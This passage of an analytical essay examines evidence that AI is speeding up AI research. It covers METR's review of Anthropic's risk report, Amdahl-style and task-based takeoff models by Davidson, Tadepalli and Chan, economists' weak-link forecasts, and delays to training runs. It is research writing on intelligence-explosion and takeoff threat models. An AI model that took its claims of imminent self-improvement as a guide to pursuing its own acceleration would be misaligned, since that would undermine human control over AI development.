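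Its reasons for crediting AI are among the things Anthropic removed, so outsiders can't check the 80 percent. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives two rival explanations. Naam argues that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with the leading companies. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their result doesn't necessarily contradict METR's, because a company can also spend money on staff, data and chips for experiments, and because they leave open how much AI contributed.

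Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. McCandlish summarised METR's conclusion as "AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own". If METR is right, AI has already nearly doubled the pace of AI research at one company without meeting the last requirement for automating it. This is good evidence for Christiano's premise that an incomplete system can have a large effect, but it doesn't show what will happen when AI can make the most important contributions too.

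METR also disagreed with Anthropic about how close the company already was to doubling its pace. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic described a large gain from AI that fell short of a doubling. In a private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called a true figure above two plausible (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and said the public report understated the acceleration overall (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

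The difference matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous abilities, includes a threshold that Anthropic reaches when it sees or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The published data give an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so they can't settle whether the rate of progress has doubled. People may therefore still disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold long after it has, even if the underlying progress is gradual.

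### From twelve times to two

Staff who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain with Claude Mythos 5. But the company's models were improving only about twice as fast, so either the staff greatly overestimated their gains or something else limited the company's progress.

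Amdahl's law gives a rough idea of how large that limit would have to be. If AI makes a fraction f of the limiting work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, then progress doubles when

1/((1−f) + f/12) = 2

The solution is f = 6/11, so by this calculation AI has sped up about 55 percent of the work that determines the company's pace, and the rest takes as long as it did before. The table shows how f changes with the two inputs.

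| Pace of progress compared with before | Staff 12 times as productive | Staff 6 times as productive | Staff 3 times as productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 25% | 28% | 35% |
| 2 times | 55% | 60% | 75% |
| 3 times | 73% | 80% | 100% |

The share depends much more on the estimate of the company's pace than on the polls. If staff are only six times as productive, the share rises from 55 to 60 percent. If progress is really 1.3 times as fast, which would not surprise METR, it falls to 25 percent.

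The 55 percent figure is only illustrative, because it combines two numbers that measure different things. One comes from staff polls, which METR regards as very weak evidence because staff answered them with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as a company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The other is a rate of improvement on benchmarks, which is not the same as the speed of research. Models also improve because companies train them with more computing power, so research could have sped up by more than the index suggests.

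Older evidence also casts doubt on what people say about their own productivity. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, wording and coarse questions of the company's staff survey. In a 2025 METR trial, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they estimated that AI had cut the time they needed by 20 percent, but it had increased that time by 19 percent (Language Log, *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The tools in that trial are long obsolete, but people may not have become any better at estimating how much time they save. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate by the same factor, about 1.5, the true figure is eight rather than 12, and the share in the calculation is 57 percent.

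The makeup of the remaining 45 percent matters more than its exact size. If it is work that people do slowly, such as choosing which experiment to run, a better model might take over some of it, and the pace would rise again. If it is time spent waiting for experiments to finish on a limited number of chips, a model that thinks faster will not remove it, though one that designs better experiments might. Staff who say they are 12 times as productive may be counting only the time they spend working, not the time they spend waiting.

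### A different way to do the sum

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic investigation or see the unredacted report. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reaches a similar gap between individuals and the company by another route. The argument has four steps:

1. A model's ability depends on the computing power used to train it and on how efficiently its software uses that power. If only the software side speeds up, it has to speed up by more than the total. Cotra estimates that software progress must be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast for total progress to double, and uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.
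2. Researchers need chips for experiments as well as their own labour. If both matter equally, labour has to increase by the square of the desired gain, so the range becomes 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so labour has to keep growing just to hold the new pace.
4. After several months of faster progress, the labour gain that the company needs is perhaps 10 times.

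This is close to the 12 times that staff reported. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside the company. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would achieve less, because ten people working together don't produce ten times as much as one. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved this gain by hiring any number of people.

Cotra's estimate agrees with the polls but doesn't confirm them, because Cotra's assumptions allow many other answers. Cotra says the true gain could be substantially higher or lower. If labour mattered twice as much as chips, for example, a threefold gain in software progress would require only about a fivefold gain in labour.

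Both calculations fit a company that is twice as fast with staff who are about 12 times as productive, but they differ on what happens if better models make staff 24 times as productive. Under Amdahl's law, if AI still speeds up only 55 percent of the limiting work, the company's pace rises from 2 to about 2.1 times the old rate, and it can never exceed 2.2 times, however productive staff become. Under Cotra's second step, software progress would rise from about 3.5 to 4.9 times its old speed. If software and training compute had contributed equally to progress before, the overall pace would rise from about 2.2 to 2.9 times the old rate. This estimate leaves out the slowdown from having used up the easy ideas.

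The difference comes from the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 between labour and chips for experiments in Cotra's calculation but 0.5 in Amdahl's law.

### AI's share of the code

Companies can count the code AI writes more easily than they can measure how much AI speeds up research. Claude's share of the code Anthropic approves rose from a low single-digit percentage in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. Anthropic reports that the amount of code a typical engineer added per day was roughly constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it. The company says the amount was eight times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026, but that this is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity because the count ignores quality.

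The share of code written by AI rose gradually from near zero to most of the total in less than a year and a half. The pace of progress roughly doubled over the same period, so AI's share of the work grew much faster than its effect on progress. Engineers who no longer type code still have to decide what it should do and check that it works.

Even staff at METR disagree about how much productivity the extra code represents. Kwa (2026) calculates that, under every standard economic model considered, eight times as much code implies that researchers' total output has more than doubled. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

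The argument depends on how researchers would use the time saved by faster coding. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding, and each line of code needs a fixed amount of thinking. Even if coding took no time, the researcher could only do twice as much thinking, and so finish twice as many projects and produce twice as much code in total. For code to rise eightfold, coding must have taken up at least seven-eighths of the day. Otherwise, either the rest of the work has also become faster or each project now uses more code.

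Anthropic could easily produce much more code without much gain in research. Kwa assumes that new code is as good and as concise as the old code. In the discussion under Kwa's post, one reader described a team that can now test more product ideas at lower cost but finds good ones about as often as before. When code is easier to produce, people also write it for less valuable purposes, so the average line is worth less. To find out whether research has sped up, Anthropic would need to count improvements to its models rather than lines of code.

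### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google have published how often their models succeed on tasks that staff give them, broken down by task length, but Anthropic has not. OpenAI released monthly data for January to July 2026 in September, and a longer series with an updated method in November. Google DeepMind published a similar chart for a single period when it released Gemini Argon.

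Naam argues that these data contradict forecasts based on benchmarks. On METR's chart, the 80 percent time horizon has doubled with each rise of about five points on Epoch's index, so forecasters can estimate a new model's horizon from its index score. By Naam's figures, the tasks that models complete 80 percent of the time in real work are 16 minutes long at OpenAI and nine minutes long at Google. The estimates from the index are about nine hours and six hours, or 33 and 41 times as long. The 16-minute figure is already higher than the one OpenAI reported, because Naam adjusted it for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the tools that the AI used.

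Part of the gap was predictable, because METR's contractors were new to each project and an expert might be up to ten times as fast as they were. Naam attributes the remaining gap of three or four times to benchmarks selecting for tasks with a clear right answer.

Naam's most important claim is that the gap between AI's time horizons on tests and on real tasks is growing. If the gap were constant, even a hundredfold difference would be only about seven doublings, or a little over two years at the recent pace on METR's chart of one doubling about every four months. But OpenAI's 80 percent horizon for real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasters would have predicted from METR's chart. If this continues, AI will progress more slowly on real research than on tests, and the forecasts will be wrong by more every month.

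The evidence for a gap between benchmarks and real work is strong. The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker, because four months is a short period and Google has published data for only one point in time. The kinds of tasks that staff hand over may also have changed. Researchers who trust a model more will give it longer and vaguer tasks, some of which it will fail, so its success rate on tasks of a given length could stay flat even while the model improves. The success rate could also rise without the model improving, if staff learn which tasks it does well and stop giving it the others. If a company gave each new model the same set of real tasks, it could separate improvements in the model from changes in the tasks.

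Naam's figures measure how well AI works alone, but METR found that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic mostly by helping people, which also limits what Naam's argument can show. An assistant with a horizon of minutes can still save a lot of time if its mistakes are easy to find. Suppose a researcher gives an AI a series of 16-minute tasks, spends a total of two minutes describing and checking each one, and redoes the one in five that fails. Each task then takes the researcher 5.2 minutes on average instead of 16, so the work goes about three times as fast. A company's whole research programme would speed up by less.

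The internal data give good reason to doubt that AI will soon run long research projects alone, but only weak reason to doubt METR's finding that progress at Anthropic has sped up. Naam accepts that METR understood the gap between tests and real work and has tried to narrow it. Naam also calls Anthropic's secrecy irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace, and wants it to publish data like OpenAI's. Such data would show whether models still fail one in five short tasks at a company whose pace has doubled.

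### What rivals could copy

How long Anthropic's lead lasts depends partly on how fast its rivals improve compared with it. If the index rises 1.9 times as fast as before for Anthropic and 1.4 times as fast for all developers together, Anthropic's lead grows each year by as much progress as used to take six months. The others, moving at 1.4 times the old pace, would need about four months to make that much progress. This is a rough guide at best, because the figure for all developers includes Anthropic's own models and METR thinks the difference may come from how the index measures them.

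Anthropic made the redactions because other developers could use the information to go faster, so it must believe that at least some of its acceleration comes from knowledge that others lack and could copy. Under Kokotajlo's corrected argument, a project needs a growing stock of such secrets to stay ahead as research accelerates. A method for using AI in research is much easier to copy than a uranium plant, so Anthropic's advantage may be short once rivals learn its methods. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards its own model that can do AI research, which it hopes to have by March 2028.

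### Whether a bottleneck is near

METR saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress at Anthropic in the next 12 months. It looked at limits on algorithmic progress, training compute, data and chips for experiments. But its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, so it is not confident in this conclusion. Readers can't assess the conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis.

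A bottleneck can also limit how much progress speeds up without stopping progress. In the calculation with Amdahl's law, the 45 percent of work that AI has not sped up would keep the pace below 2.2 times the old rate, but the company's models would still improve quickly. So METR's finding that nothing will stop progress is compatible with a ceiling on acceleration. METR considers further acceleration a significant risk because it saw neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns, though it acknowledges it may have missed something important.

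If, over the next few generations of models, staff report larger and larger gains while the index keeps rising at about twice its old rate, something other than their own speed is limiting the company. If the index accelerates to three times its old rate or more without faster growth in training compute, the calculation's fixed ceiling is wrong, either because AI has started to contribute to the remaining 45 percent of the work or because faster staff can make up for other shortages. METR's current interval includes both 2.1 and 2.8, so it is too wide to distinguish the two. A company would need to test several more models to narrow it.

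Other records would help to identify the bottleneck. If experiments wait longer for chips as AI writes more code, computing power is becoming the limit. If chips stand idle until someone decides what to run, the limit is human judgement or how fast people can check AI's work. Anthropic could also give its newest model to randomly chosen research teams a month before the others, and compare how many useful improvements each group finds. This would replace the polls with a measurement, although the difference would look too small if teams shared their results.

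## Forecasts in which AI takes over work task by task

METR measured how fast Anthropic was moving in October 2026. To predict when AI will do all of the work, a forecaster also needs a model of how each stage of automation leads to the next. The usual method treats work as a long list of tasks that AI gradually takes over as it improves. An elasticity of substitution determines how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. Forecasts made with such methods range from fully automated AI research in 2027 to economic growth of only 2.5 percent a year in 2075. A few assumptions account for most of the difference.

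### Davidson's model of 2023

In a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from doing a fifth of cognitive tasks to doing all of them. He counted a task as cognitive if a person could do it remotely or if the brain does it, which includes the part of a plumber's job that involves looking at a pipe and working out what is wrong. He weighted each task by its economic value in 2020. AI could "readily automate" a task if firms could profitably adapt to it within a year and there were enough chips to run AI in place of everyone who did the task.

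Davidson's starting point of 20 percent was fairly arbitrary. He thought one or two successes, such as automated driving, might be enough to reach 5 percent, and that by 50 percent AI would already be transforming the economy. At 20 percent, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to a world output of roughly $100 trillion.

The model measures progress in effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. If the algorithms of 2025 need a tenth as much computation as those of 2020 to get the same result, each unit of computation in 2025 counts as ten units in 2020. The length of takeoff is the gap in effective compute between its start and its end, divided by how fast effective compute grows over that period.

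Davidson's best guess was that an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute in training as one able to do 20 percent of them. Because the evidence was weak and conflicting, a gap of anywhere from 10 to 100 million times seemed plausible. GPT-3 had used about 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and Davidson guessed that closing the gap might take two more increases of that size, or about 100,000 times as much compute. Data on human brain size and IQ suggested a gap of only about 100 times. If the last tasks required training on problems that take months to think through, the gap would be more than 100,000 times.

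How quickly AI crosses the gap depends on better algorithms, cheaper chips and more money. Davidson estimated that human investment alone would roughly triple effective compute each year, so crossing the gap would take about eight years. A more careful simulation that also left out AI's contribution gave about 12 years. The estimate fell to about five years when the simulation included AI speeding up research on algorithms and chips and making the economy richer as it takes over tasks.

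Davidson then ran the simulation many times with different assumptions and got a median takeoff of about three years. Takeoff lasted less than 0.8 years in 10% of runs and more than 12.5 years in another 10%. The median was shorter than takeoff in the best-guess scenario partly because the gap has to be small if powerful AI turns out to be easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Davidson also expected superintelligence less than a year after AI could do every cognitive task.

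Davidson models bottlenecks by assuming an elasticity of substitution of about two-thirds between tasks. If AI does a share x of the tasks, people can concentrate on the rest, which raises output by a factor of at least 1/(1−x). With unlimited AI workers, the factor can be as high as 1/(1−x)³. Automating half of all tasks therefore multiplies output by 2 to 8, automating three-quarters by 4 to 64, and automating 95 percent by 20 to 8,000. The lower figures are the limit given by Amdahl's law, and the upper figures are much larger because Davidson assumed a mild bottleneck.

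The full model adds a second limit, because neither people nor AI can do the work of machines. Davidson made a "wild guess" that unlimited AI doing all cognitive work, with no additional machinery, would raise world output only about sixfold but speed up research on computer hardware about a hundredfold.

Partial automation is valuable throughout this model, as Christiano would expect. But the model assumes that abilities improve continuously with research and that the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute, so it can't be used to test whether a last requirement might arrive late. It also leaves out delays in deploying new systems. Davidson knew this and used judgement to widen the final estimates, giving a 10 percent chance that takeoff takes less than four months and a 10 percent chance that it takes more than 20 years.

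### How events since 2023 compare

Algorithms have improved much faster than Davidson assumed. His model initially had their efficiency doubling every two and a half years. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the computation needed to train a model to GPT-2's standard fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, halving about every nine months. The two figures measure slightly different things, and Davidson chose a cautious number because he expected progress towards general AI to be slower than progress on any one measure.

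AI is still far from automating a fifth of all tasks in the economy. Davidson estimated that automating 1 percent of them would add about half a trillion dollars a year to world output. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, puts the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion in July 2026. Even if AI added ten times that revenue to world output, it would have automated only about 2 percent of tasks by Davidson's estimate.

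AI research is much further along. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. By this measure, Anthropic's research has passed Davidson's starting threshold. However, the figures come from Anthropic's own ratings of its staff's work, and they cover only the work AI did, not everything it could have done.

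At that level of automation, Davidson's formula implies that research output should be 1.4 to 2.5 times as high as it would be without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculates from METR's estimates that AI is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is within that range. This is a weak test of the formula, because AI also helps with tasks that it can't complete alone, and research output isn't the same as progress.

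In Davidson's simulations, going from 20 to 100 percent of the tasks in software and hardware research took a median of 4.3 years. Counting from summer 2026, that would put full automation at about the end of 2030. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, now expects it much sooner. Its milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly when a company would be better off with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave this a 50 percent chance of arriving before 2029, the earliest forecast in the group. In an update published five days after METR's report on Anthropic, Lifland and colleagues say they all now expect it in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

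A takeoff in AI research of only about a year would be close to the fastest tenth of the cases Davidson considered. Davidson's median date for AI able to do all cognitive tasks was 2043. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and would be surprised if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

The AI Futures Project has also had to work out what level of partial progress corresponds to full automation. Its earlier model used METR's time horizons to estimate when AI would replace human programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that nobody knows which time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would. They now prefer to take the factor by which AI speeds up programmers, subtract one, and assume that the result keeps doubling at a steady rate until it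 reaches the level they expect of a full replacement. This avoids choosing an arbitrary horizon, but it assumes that the last part of the work will be automated at the same pace as the earlier parts.

### When human-only tasks hold research back

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines that assumption with a model of AI research in which people always do some of the tasks. Tadepalli uses the model to study whether AI software can keep accelerating its own improvement while the number of chips and human researchers stays fixed, a scenario forecasters call a software-only intelligence explosion.

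In the model, better AI helps research in two ways. It becomes more efficient, so the same chips do more work on the tasks AI can already do. It also becomes more capable, so a smaller share of tasks requires people. Neither improvement is enough by itself because the tasks are complements, meaning that a large amount of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another.

An example with an elasticity of 0.5 shows why. Suppose a company has 100 human researchers and chips that can do the work of either 1,000 or a million more. The table gives the company's research output, scaled so that the 100 people alone would produce 100.

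| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 1,000 researchers | AI labour worth 1 million researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 364 | 400 |
| 90 percent | 1,099 | 9,920 |

If AI can do only half of the tasks, making it a thousand times as efficient raises output by only about 10 percent, because people still do the other half. If AI labour stays at 1,000 researchers, raising AI's share of tasks from 50 to 90 percent triples output. Output can then rise no higher than 1,100, the total number of human and AI researchers, because the same chips have to cover more tasks. Making AI a thousand times as efficient and also raising its share of tasks to 90 percent increases output 27-fold.

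Ideas also get harder to find, so each round of progress costs more research than the last. For progress to accelerate, a doubling of all the research done so far has to produce more than one doubling of efficiency. It also has to produce more than one doubling of the ceiling that human-only tasks place on output. That ceiling is

L × (1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

where L is the number of human researchers, α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity. Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both conditions hold, and in the long run the weaker of the two sets the pace. If efficiency grows quickly but the human share shrinks too slowly, research ends up waiting for people. If the human share shrinks quickly but efficiency grows too slowly, the company has a workforce of AI researchers that can try everything but hardly grows.

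In this model, progress can explode even though AI never does every task, depending on how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks. If that share stopped shrinking at 5 percent, output could never rise above a fixed limit, whose size depends heavily on the elasticity. Research could still reach about 2,000 times what people alone produce at an elasticity of 0.61, Tadepalli's main estimate, but only 20 times at an elasticity of zero. Tadepalli's range runs from 0 to 0.83, so current evidence can't establish whether a remaining 5 percent would be a severe bottleneck or almost irrelevant.

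Tadepalli then estimated both conditions from recent data. Efficiency has been rising about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies have been growing about 2.4-fold a year, far faster than the 25 percent Davidson had assumed. Each doubling of research has therefore produced about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, barely enough for progress to accelerate.

To estimate how fast the human share is shrinking, Tadepalli combined the growth of METR's time horizons with data on how long METR's tasks take people. This implies that each doubling of the horizon lets AI do 60 percent of the remaining human-only work. Once the growth due to more training compute is removed, each doubling of research produces 3.45 doublings of the human ceiling, far more than is needed for progress to accelerate.

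When every input is treated as uncertain, both conditions hold in 49 percent of simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. Efficiency is the weaker condition in 80 percent of simulations, which is a more robust result. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty about the outcome, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten.

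The capability estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. METR's own results contradict this, since GPT-5 always succeeded at some tasks of a given length and always failed at others. Naam also presents evidence that horizons grow more slowly in real work than on tests. But the estimate has a lot of room for error. With Tadepalli's other inputs unchanged, the capability condition would still hold if horizons doubled every 15 months instead of about every four.

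A permanent gap in what AI can do would be a more serious problem than slower growth. If AI can't do some research tasks for reasons unrelated to their length, longer horizons won't help, and the share of research left to humans will stop shrinking. The model also covers only the chips that run AI researchers, so it can't show whether a shortage of chips for experiments would stop an explosion.

### What happens after full automation

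Chan and colleagues instead start with AI that already does all AI research. The group includes the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Their central quantity is r, the returns to research effort, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. It plays the same role as Tadepalli's efficiency condition.

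Once AI does all the research, doubling its efficiency doubles the research workforce. If r is above 1, each doubling of the workforce leads to more than one further doubling, and progress accelerates. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace, and if r is below 1, it slows. Chan and colleagues used historical data to estimate r in three subfields of AI, and their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. If r stayed at those levels and nothing else limited progress, the pace would reach ten times today's within about a year and a half of full automation.

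In the simplest version of the model, in which researchers never duplicate each other's work, the pace rises by a factor of 2^(1−1/r) each time efficiency doubles. That is 12 percent per doubling at the low end of the range, where r is 1.2, and 39 percent at the high end, where r is 1.9. A tenfold increase in pace therefore takes about 20 doublings of efficiency at the low end, a million-fold improvement, and about seven at the high end.

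The time to a tenfold acceleration also depends on the starting pace. By Tadepalli's preferred measure, the computing power needed to run a model of fixed ability halves about every seven months. Starting from that pace, it would take about 1.6 years to reach a tenfold acceleration if r is 1.9, but more than four and a half years if r is 1.2. With the lower r, reaching it within a year and a half would require a much faster start. Full automation might provide one, since Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers.

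Other estimates of r are lower. Tadepalli cites Ege Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.83 for computer chess, which would mean that progress slows even after full automation. All of these estimates come from periods when people did most of the research and computing power was growing, so they may not apply when AI does the research on a fixed number of chips.

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why progress could stay slow even if r is above 1. Training runs can take three months or more, and internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Reinforcement learning can make up for some of the missing text, but in fields such as biology it may depend on slow and costly feedback from the real world. The evidence on whether experiments will run short of chips is mixed.

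Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress is already self-sustaining, meaning that it would accelerate without any more people or chips. They say this requires each extra point of AI ability on Epoch's index to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive, and they calculate a gain of roughly 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, ten more points would multiply research productivity by about 2.4, short of the fourfold increase needed.

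This doesn't contradict METR's finding that Anthropic is moving about twice as fast, because Anthropic's chips and staff are still growing. AI can greatly speed up progress long before it can sustain the acceleration on its own. Cunningham and colleagues also see signs that the 9 percent is rising. Cotra, Cunningham's colleague at METR, is more alarmed. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Cotra's view that some evidence "naively implies that we would reach extreme superintelligence within a year". The magazine also quotes Christiano, who sees a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Expecting takeoff to be gradual is not a reason to expect it to come late.

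### Weak links in the whole economy

Most economists who use the same kind of model expect much slower change. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied it to AI in a 2017 paper that later work builds on. According to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), the 2017 paper showed that bottlenecks may limit how much automation speeds up growth, but that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) puts more weight on the first result, that the sectors hardest to improve hold growth back even if AI takes over research.

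Jones and Tonetti tried to measure this effect in American history. They assume an elasticity well below 1, so every task is a weak link that unlimited output of all the others can't replace. To find out which tasks machines had taken over and when, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a step they call "heroic". They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving, productivity growth in the private economy from then to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

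In their account, partial automation has been the main source of growth for decades, and its benefits have arrived slowly. They expect growth to accelerate as automation produces ideas that lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite in about 2060, but only when AI takes over the last weak links. Even this extreme case is decades slower than the AI Futures Project's forecasts.

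Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the disagreement between the two groups to weak links. Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) also attributes it to different views about the speed of automation. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, because he expects automation to happen earlier than Jones and Tonetti assume.

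A rough calculation shows how growth depends on that speed. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5, machines can do unlimited amounts of the tasks they have taken over, and people don't get better at theirs. Output then grows twice as fast as the human-only share of work shrinks. For output to grow 2.5 percent a year, the human share must shrink by 1.25 percent a year. Growth of 13 percent requires it to shrink by 6.5 percent, and growth of 30 percent requires 15 percent. Tadepalli's figures imply that better software alone is shrinking the human share of AI research by about 70 percent a year.

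People who accept the same formula and even the same elasticity can therefore disagree by decades if one estimates the speed of automation from the history of American industry and the other from METR's chart. The forecasts also differ in what they cover. Jones and Tonetti are forecasting an economy full of physical work, and even Davidson thought that automating all cognitive work would raise output only about sixfold without more machines.

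The two views are closer on AI research. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 model, by Davidson and three economists, in which automating software and hardware research fast enough can cause an explosion despite the remaining bottlenecks. If AI research took off while most of the economy changed slowly, the economists who expect a slow takeoff and the forecasters who expect a fast one would both be partly right, because AI capabilities would take off quickly and their impact more slowly.

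### Delaying one input while the others continue

The same reasoning applies when a company deliberately holds back one input. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's main training run by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

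Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay in starting a training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about a twentieth of the delay's length. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because research continues during the delay, and the training run can use the results once it starts. If the estimate is right, Anthropic has also given up much less than six weeks of its lead.

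Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, applied throughout takeoff, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

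A shorter wait has a larger effect than the six-week delay because it applies to every new model and slows the feedback itself. But research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

These numbers depend on how easily the forecasting model lets one input replace another. If nothing could substitute for a new training run, a six-week delay would postpone everything that depended on it by six weeks. Companies can partly substitute for a new run by continuing to train an existing AI model. But the AI Futures Project's estimate isn't independent evidence that training runs are replaceable, because its forecasting model already assumes that research can largely make up for the delay.

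### How past forecasts have done

Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including some of Todd's own, with what happened. Nearly everyone had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, and the general public were the furthest off, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that a reader who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

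Todd forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Most forecasters expected the 80 percent time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would have $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the companies passed that figure in July.

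The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by its AI agents, to the Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

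Todd gives two reasons for the errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration would last, so many of Todd's forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd also misjudged how benchmark scores rise. Going from 2 to 4 percent can take as much progress as going from 10 to 20 percent, so a low score may be much closer to a high one than it looks. Conjunctive tasks, which require every step to succeed, can mislead forecasters in the same way.

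Forecasters did much better on the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The record is good evidence against forecasts of slow progress on AI tests, but it gives little reason to reject Jones and Tonetti's view that weak links delay AI's economic effects.

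*AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario of a very fast takeoff, was among the most accurate forecasts, since events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as it described. That is a reason to take the group's new forecast seriously. But in about three months, Kokotajlo, already the group's most bullish member, moved from even odds by the end of 2028 to probably 2027, mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic. The report's estimate is very uncertain, so a better measurement could change his forecast by as much again.

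## Computing power, chips and data centres as scarce inputs

AI research is a software task, but chips may still be a bottleneck, because researchers test ideas by training models on chips, and the AI systems that might replace those researchers run on chips too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power running coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. If most new ideas need a large experiment, a shortage of chips will limit a company's progress however many AI researchers it has.

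METR saw no such limit approaching at Anthropic, but its analysis is not public, so outsiders have to rely on economists' estimates of how well researchers' work can make up for a shortage of computing power. These estimates vary greatly depending on what the economists count.

### Whether thinking can replace experiments

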